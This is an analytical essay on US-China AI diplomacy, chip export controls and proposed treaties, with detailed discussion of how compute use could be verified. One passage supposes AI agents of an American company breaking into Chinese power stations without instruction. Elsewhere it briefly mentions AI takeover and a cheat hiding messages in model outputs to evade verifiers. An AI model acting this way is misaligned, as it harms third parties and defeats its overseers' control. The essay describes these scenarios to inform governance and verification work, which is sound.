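BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a page on a news aggregation site, gives the most ambitious account of the summit. It reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails". It reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo also reported that the leaders had agreed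 to maintain the trade truce, while Reuters thought the truce's future would depend on their next meeting, in December. The reported guardrails are weak evidence of a new commitment without a text or a list of measures.

Bessent gave a more specific account in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not its military use, so it is compatible with his version but doesn't confirm it.

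Bessent also described the promise in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and then referring to "major military actions". Only the first wording might cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, a kind of weapon that navies have used for decades. "Involved" could also mean that a human approves every target or only that a human switches the system on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

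If China confirms the promise, it will be broader than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be a change from February 2026, when both governments declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. But it would restrict only how armies use AI, so both countries could still build any systems they like.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

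It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of that meeting does not mention it. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as due that month. Both official texts call the November meeting the "next exchange", which implies that the governments count the September trade talks as the first.

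The incident channel also seems to have been unfinished in mid-November. On 10 November, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing were setting it up, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

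Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gives the clearest list of unsettled questions in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post about the agenda for the November AI talks between China and the United States. In it, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations says the two countries plan to make progress on specific problems. The post suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The post also calls for more countries to take part.

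Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Caixin article goes further and proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to the rules legislatures are writing at home. But a shared list of tests would not slow development unless failing a test delayed the model.

### How an incident channel could lower the pressure

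Suppose AI agents belonging to an American company break into the computers of Chinese power stations without being told to. Chinese engineers would see an attack from American data centres, and their government would have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate. If the two governments had a working channel, the company would alert Washington, and Washington would tell Beijing who was responsible and how to recognise and block the agents. Beijing could compare this with its own records. If the details matched and the attack stopped, it would have less reason to retaliate or to speed up work on its own cyberweapons.

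How much a warning should reassure Beijing depends on how likely Washington is to lie. In a hypothetical example, Beijing sees a 40% chance that the attack is deliberate. It believes Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. A warning lowers Beijing's estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.48), or about 14%. Silence raises it to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. If Washington would warn as often after a deliberate attack as after an accident, a warning would not change Beijing's estimate.

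The 73% shows that having a channel carries a risk, because a government that doesn't use it looks guilty even if it has not yet heard about the accident. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, which is far too slow for a crisis between nuclear powers. A domestic rule requiring developers to tell the federal government within hours would make the channel much more useful and directly reduce the danger between states.

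Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Officials who have exchanged minor warnings know whom to call, and each true warning makes the next one easier to believe.

Governments find it hard to keep up regular talks when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue began within trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it too.

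Like the Cold War hotline, even a perfect channel would not limit development, because neither country would have to delay a model. It would reduce only the pressure to race that comes from mistaking a rival's accidents for attacks. It would not weaken a state's desire to get superintelligence first for the power it would bring. The channel could even make racing seem slightly safer, because accidents would be less likely to start a war.

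### How chip export controls work

Export controls are the main American policy for slowing China's progress in AI. Companies need a licence to sell China chips that exceed performance limits set by the Commerce Department. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Separate rules restrict the machines and memory that China would need to make its own chips.

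The details of the limits affect what China can buy. The first rule, from October 2022, multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower connections.

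The department closed that gap a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scored 2,368. The Trump administration has since allowed sales under licence of the H200, which scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much as the H20.

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne, the new rules included chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had let companies train models on chips they could not legally import. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

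The AI race may not fully explain the timing. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which put pressure on officials to look firm. The meeting was still warm. Controls and talks can evidently coexist, at least while the talks require little of either side.

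### Whether controls give room for caution

Supporters of the controls argue that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. In the earlier example of a slowdown, American companies working at half speed reached a dangerous level of ability after 24 months, five months after the Chinese companies. If tighter controls slowed the Chinese companies to two-thirds of their speed, they would need 28.5 months instead of 19, and the American companies could work at half speed and still get there first.

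This argument holds only if the controls work and the United States uses the time they gain for safety. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks, which is a reason to keep the lead rather than use it up on safety work. Trump treats the lead as a reason to reject restraint.

Critics reply that controls make China hurry. *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, a Fortune commentary (Liu, 2026), argues that American containment is fuelling China's plans for technology. The mechanism is the security dilemma. Washington may intend the controls as a precaution, but if Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, self-sufficiency in chips becomes a matter of national security.

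Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a third possibility, in which constraints change the direction of Chinese work more than its speed. Developers who are short of chips have reason to focus on cheaper models, open weights or everyday uses. If so, controls might make China less likely to compete over superintelligence without reducing the wider rivalry.

### Evidence on the effects of controls

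Some evidence suggests that the controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But Chinese models trail American ones by only months despite the wide gap in computing power, so Chinese companies have made up for much of the shortage with efficient methods.

The controls also have gaps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, it is hard to tell how well the ban works.

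Some evidence also supports the critics. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Part of the increase came from companies stockpiling machines before governments could ban them. But much of the equipment makes older kinds of chips, and China had set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

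The United States loosened its rules on H200 sales, but Bessent said China had placed few orders while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Chinese buyers are refusing chips that would help them now, Beijing seems to value independence more than speed, at least for the moment. Washington could offer to lift its controls in return for limits on Chinese AI, but that offer is worth less to a government that no longer wants to rely on American suppliers.

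Which effect matters more depends largely on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a chip shortage in China now could decide the race, and China's own chip industry would develop too late to change the result. If it takes 15 years, China may have its own advanced chips, and the United States will have lost a source of influence. Someone who expects a short race has a better case for controls than someone who expects a long one, even if they agree on the facts so far.

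### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN has created two bodies that cover civilian AI, neither of which can make binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to publish yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

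In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The panel has no such power, but American opposition makes the panel's findings less likely to influence the country with the most advanced developers.

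If two governments were racing only because each underestimated the other's fear of a catastrophe, a shared assessment that both accepted could still help by making those fears easier to see. But the panel excludes military AI, which is a serious weakness here because military advantage is one of the main reasons to race.

In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that a few countries and companies might monopolise AI and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries.

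The proposal would serve China's interests, since a country that writes international standards can make them suit its companies. It could also make falling behind in AI less harmful for countries that have no frontier developers. But China designed it to spread AI and coordinate rules, and its public plans contain no limit on the most advanced models. If the United States does not join, countries could split into two groups with different technology and standards, which would make a common agreement harder to reach.

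### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are countries that have international influence but cannot match the United States or China. Britain, France and South Korea used their influence to organise the AI summits. In 2025, Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. The American and Chinese governments might have found it difficult to host such a meeting in their own capitals.

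A few middle powers control technology that both the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies other essential equipment, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips use. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China. Without those restrictions, the American controls would have been much easier to get round. The limits on rented computing power will likewise depend on the cooperation of the countries that host the data centres.

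These suppliers could in principle ask the United States for safety tests or a voice in decisions about advanced models in return. So far they have mostly acted separately and as American allies. A small country that withheld supplies would risk tariffs and the loss of military protection, and buyers might simply turn to another supplier. ASML has no rival for its best machines, which gives the Netherlands unusual influence, but using it against Washington would hurt a country that relies on NATO.

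Middle powers may do more by helping others judge the evidence. A testing institute in a third country could examine models from both sides, if the developers agreed, and publish results that neither government had written. The institute would need skilled staff and money, so setting it up is part of domestic preparation as well as diplomacy.

### Jobs and social change

The American and Chinese governments have said almost nothing to each other in public about AI and jobs. None of the eight items in the September text mentions employment, and neither does Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. The phrase "risks and benefits" could cover jobs, but when Bessent described the dialogue, he focused on incidents, testing and human control.

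Larger meetings have done slightly more. The Paris statement of 2025, which China signed and the United States did not, called for AI that "positively shapes the future of work" and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. The international scientific report that began at Bletchley Park covers risks to the labour market, and the UN dialogue's subjects include AI's social and economic effects. These are ways to share knowledge, but they provide no money to displaced workers and don't address the tax competition that could make support harder to afford.

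Governments can do most of what helps workers without a foreign rival's consent, which is one reason to leave jobs off the agenda of a short summit. But both countries lack good data on how AI affects hiring, and they could compare what they know without revealing military secrets. The officials who began the dialogue, a treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for economic policy, were better placed to discuss unemployment than to judge whether an AI system has escaped control.

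## Treaty designs and tests of verification

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents. Researchers and campaigners have designed stronger agreements that would limit AI development. All of them need a way for each government to check that the others are complying, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

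In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Steve Bannon and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or what inspectors would measure.

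A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft agreement with those details. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to check. It could respond to a breach with sanctions and, if those failed, sabotage or military force. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on the scale of today's frontier models.

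### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, recommends a slower route to superintelligence rather than a lasting halt. In the scenario, a US-China agreement called "Plan A" delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country declares its AI computing power and the whole world pauses new training while existing models stay in use. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Rodriguez and Cox add that the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did.

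*Executive summary*, an online digest of Plan A, predicts that any pause meant to be permanent would collapse within years or decades, and that the race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. A longer pause would also give a secret project more time to succeed. Plan A is designed to make its own collapse less dangerous by placing each side's newest data centres where the other side can reach them, so that a government that broke the agreement could quickly lose the machines it needed.

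In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder step that companies could take from January 2027. Each company would report how it divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Independent auditors would check the reports, and a cap would limit capabilities research to 15% of the total. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should therefore use it to set up Plan A or MIRI's moratorium.

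### A shared agency or project

Governments could also put the most dangerous work under international control. The weaker version is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether each of the agency's methods could work for AI.

In the stronger version, states would pool money, staff and chips in one laboratory and ban frontier development anywhere else. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. It would simplify inspection, because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a breach. But the members would have to agree on who controlled the result, and a single laboratory would be an obvious target for spies or for a government that wanted to seize it. The United States would also have to give up its lead before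 it could trust the new authority, a difficulty that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to reach superintelligence alone, others would disable its project, at first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The threat of this would deter every state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that Plan A also relies partly on the threat of sabotage.

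Deterrence of this kind requires each state to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will not. A state might therefore strike too early, which could start a war, or too late. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. He also lists hiding and hardening AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. A state that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to conceal the facilities that a treaty's inspectors would need to see.

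| Design | Who joins | Limit | Who enforces it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (MIRI's draft) | A coalition led by the US and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unmonitored chips, some research | Member governments, with a coordinating body | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage or force |
| Plan A | The US and China, later all major AI and chip countries | All new training at first, then secret research | Each government at home, while others check | Each side can disable data centres within its reach |
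| Shared project | States that pool staff, money and chips | Frontier work outside the project | An international agency | Loss of access, plus penalties from members |
| Deterrence | Nobody signs anything | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Each state alone | Cyberattacks, then possibly strikes |

### Counting chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes workable ways to check compliance with an AI agreement and the political barriers to them. Inspectors must establish that a state's declared data centres are used only as the state says, and that it has no large undeclared ones.

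Verification starts with counting chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* would use such bottlenecks by requiring the few companies that design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and by having auditors watch the factories. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

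Counting would work better for new chips than for those already in circulation. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely, which suggests that the first inventory would have a large error. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden sites by their heat, power lines and building work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods for finding such sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

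### Locating chips

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is. It sends the chip a message that can be answered only with a secret key stored inside that chip, and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a buyer in Texas is not in China, but someone who extracted the key could reply from another device, wherever the chip was.

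This layer is close to use. Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips. Neither tests the technology against a government determined to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds a monitoring system and another tries to defeat it, with targets for detecting moved chips and excess network traffic. Although Lucid sells such technology, paying a team to defeat it is a better test than a demonstration.

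### Checking what the chips did

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it calculates. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) contrast this with nuclear inspections in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. A calculation leaves no physical trace, whereas uranium for a bomb is more highly enriched than uranium for a power station, and an inspector can measure the difference.

One response is to build the rules into the chip. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a secure processor that blocks forbidden calculations and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Governments could change its rules only if enough of them agreed. The processor is still a design, and using it would require making and installing new chips. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's latest system already encrypts the connections between 72 AI processors and lets customers verify its security cryptographically.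 But a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust proof from an American company's chip.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a system that operators could add to existing data centres:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic and turn it into hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data.
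2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some records at random, and the owner feeds the data for them into a sealed set of computers.
4. Those computers repeat the calculation and disclose only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether it followed the rules.

At least three computers would repeat each calculation: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party trusts. No result would leave the room unless they all agreed, so neither side would have to rely on the other's hardware.

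Random checks can deter large-scale cheating even when inspectors check only a small share of records. If they check one record in 1,000, a cheater with 1,000 forbidden records has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). With 5,000 forbidden records, the chance is below 1%.

The system works only if a repeated calculation gives the same result. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which can change a model's choice of words. *DiFR* (2025) reports that over 98% of tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces, matched exactly when a verifier repeated the work. A cheat could hide messages in the rest. If 2% of tokens allow a choice between two options, a million tokens can carry about 20,000 hidden bits, far too few to smuggle out a model but enough for a short secret. The method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*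 (2026) removes much of this mismatch by predicting the exact outputs of four kinds of Nvidia chip, without slowing the original calculation. Cankaya calls its software a proof of concept that nobody has yet made efficient.

Those tests cover inference, the running of a finished model. Checking training is harder, because a run can last months on thousands of chips. *OVIG* (2026) checks training by repeating selected steps and accepting small differences that hardware would produce even if the developer's account were true. Examining only the finished model would not prove that the developer trained it as declared.

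During a pause like Plan A's, inspectors could instead make training impractical by limiting how fast chips can send data. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers mostly send text. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Developers are working on training methods that exchange far less data, so inspectors would also want to erase each rack's memory regularly. *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which inspectors fill the memory with random numbers and ask for them back. The owner can return those numbers only by deleting everything else. In an early test by Amodo, a British company, erasing one rack took about a day, which is too slow for routine use, and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

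Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room. They are a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of Llama 2, released in 2023. Checking only a sample of tokens might make this practical. If a proof needs a million times as much computing as generating the token did, a data centre that reserves 0.1% of its capacity for proofs can check one token in a billion.

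In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked on verification full time and that total spending had been under £15 million. He runs Amodo and wants government support, so he has an interest in describing the field as neglected, but his company is also building one of the few pilots. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and concluded on 1 December 2026 that the tools were not ready. A pause today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make a pause much cheaper by letting data centres keep running.

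### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can enter a building and count machines without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for audits. The top level, which is not yet feasible, includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, but it invited them, so their access does not show whether inspections would work in a hostile state.

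Disagreement over how often inspectors may visit can prevent a treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and continued testing underground. An AI agreement might similarly begin with what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres.

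People inside a secret project may know more about it than any sensor could detect. *Verification of Frontier AI* includes protection for whistleblowers among its methods. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 87%. At 0.1% each, it is 18%. The real figure would depend on how harshly the state punishes leaks, so whistleblowing is likely to work better in the United States than in China, and Beijing could reasonably question whether that is fair.

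### How much a cheat would have to hide

Suppose a state signs an agreement and then secretly trains one model with 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the state needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts.

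If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as the outside estimate suggests, the project would later need far fewer chips to reach the same ability.

| When the state starts | Operations | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

If the state diverts 32,000 chips from a factory's output, the sales records will not match the count in data centres. If it moves them from a declared site, they will stop responding to location checks, and inspectors can demand to see any chips the state claims are broken. If it trains a model inside a declared data centre, inspectors may find a mismatch when they repeat the calculations. The state is most likely to avoid detection if it uses chips bought before the agreement, which no inventory lists.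 Inspectors could then look only for signs of the building, its electricity use and its staff. A 45-megawatt site is hard to disguise, but a 1.3-megawatt site would fit inside an ordinary factory, and only a leak or a spy might reveal it within two years.

Even the top row may overstate the difficulty, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and a cap at that level would not restrict such models.

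But training one model that matches today's best is much easier than overtaking everyone else. To overtake them, a secret project would also need computing power for thousands of experiments and for running AI researchers. Plan A models a secret project with about 500,000 H100s or the equivalent, in a world that has around 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The secret project would then have one two-hundredth of the open projects' research capacity. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors disagreed about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

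Limits on total research computing address the problem better than limits on single runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any agreement short of switching chips off needs verified reports on how companies use all their computing power, because otherwise a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The longer web version of the reallocation proposal, by Dean and Larsen, finds its basic auditing method too weak for a slowdown but estimates that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using the permitted 15% might be using 21%.

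A treaty could also limit the research itself, as MIRI's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking such limits, from finding covert projects to monitoring the organisations most likely to break the rules. Plan A would instead make companies publish their algorithms so that nobody can hide a breakthrough, though anyone running a secret project could read them too. Critics of Plan A would rather restrict publication. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

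### The sceptics' case

The contributions to the RAND and Perry World House collection broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspections thorough enough to catch a violation would also expose a state's military and economic secrets.

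Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead. It would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others could check, rather than limit AI as such. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could make military AI less alarming, but it would do little about superintelligence, which a civilian laboratory might build first.

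Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, doubts that slowing down is safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety.

Other critics say that even perfect verification would leave the main political question open. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would refuse to do. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that the plan explains how to make computing visible but lacks procedures for deciding what to do next.

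Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept permanent second place, and wants the United States to push China into a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can afford to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. But China would have good reason to reject any agreement that fixed that ratio.

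### When partial verification is enough

The dead-zone argument is strongest against verification that lets inspectors read everything. Hashes and sealed computers are intended to avoid this problem by letting inspectors check a calculation without seeing its contents. No rival governments have jointly tested these methods, so they weaken the argument but do not refute it.

A state that fears the technology also needs less proof than one that wants to win. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to pause. Suppose its estimate starts at 30%, and inspections that would catch 60% of cheats find nothing. The estimate rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 52%, so the state should pause even though inspections would miss 40% of cheats. If it thought a catastrophe was only 1.5 times as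 bad as victory is good, it would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Inspections could then help only by triggering a punishment.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise concludes from nuclear history that good verification avoids planning around the worst case. James Fearon's chapter in the sceptics' own collection supports this view by arguing that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If he is right, an undetected breach would harm the other side much less than Aschenbrenner fears.

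Partial verification still has to be quick enough to find a secret project before it succeeds, and it has to produce few false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. He wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice. American and Soviet scientists settled similar questions in 1988 by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Milton wants international experiments on AI verification in 2027. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, provides at least some shared groundwork. It is a joint study of precedents and limits, with authors from both Chinese and Western institutions.

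### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Governments may want a strong agreement only after something has gone badly wrong, when they have no time to write one. Chatham House therefore proposes that they draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. It cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators. An American-led draft had existed for years, so negotiators could move quickly once the politics changed.

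Chatham House sets three conditions: states should settle the main obligations and the method of enforcement in the draft, divide it into separate parts so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis, and rely on existing institutions wherever possible. Because drafting commits nobody, officials may be able to discuss limits that their leaders would reject today.

Hydrofluorocarbons were an easier case, because companies already had substitutes and inspectors had no secrets to protect. A draft AI treaty would also become outdated faster. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve in five years what takes nearly 8 × 10²⁷ today. The draft would therefore need a rule for lowering its limits.

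Chatham House also wants governments to prepare domestic emergency powers, with defined triggers and judicial oversight, so that officials can demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system. A treaty would need similar laws, because foreign inspectors can enter a private data centre only if the host country allows it. If a legislature starts writing that law only after an accident, the agreement could be delayed by months.
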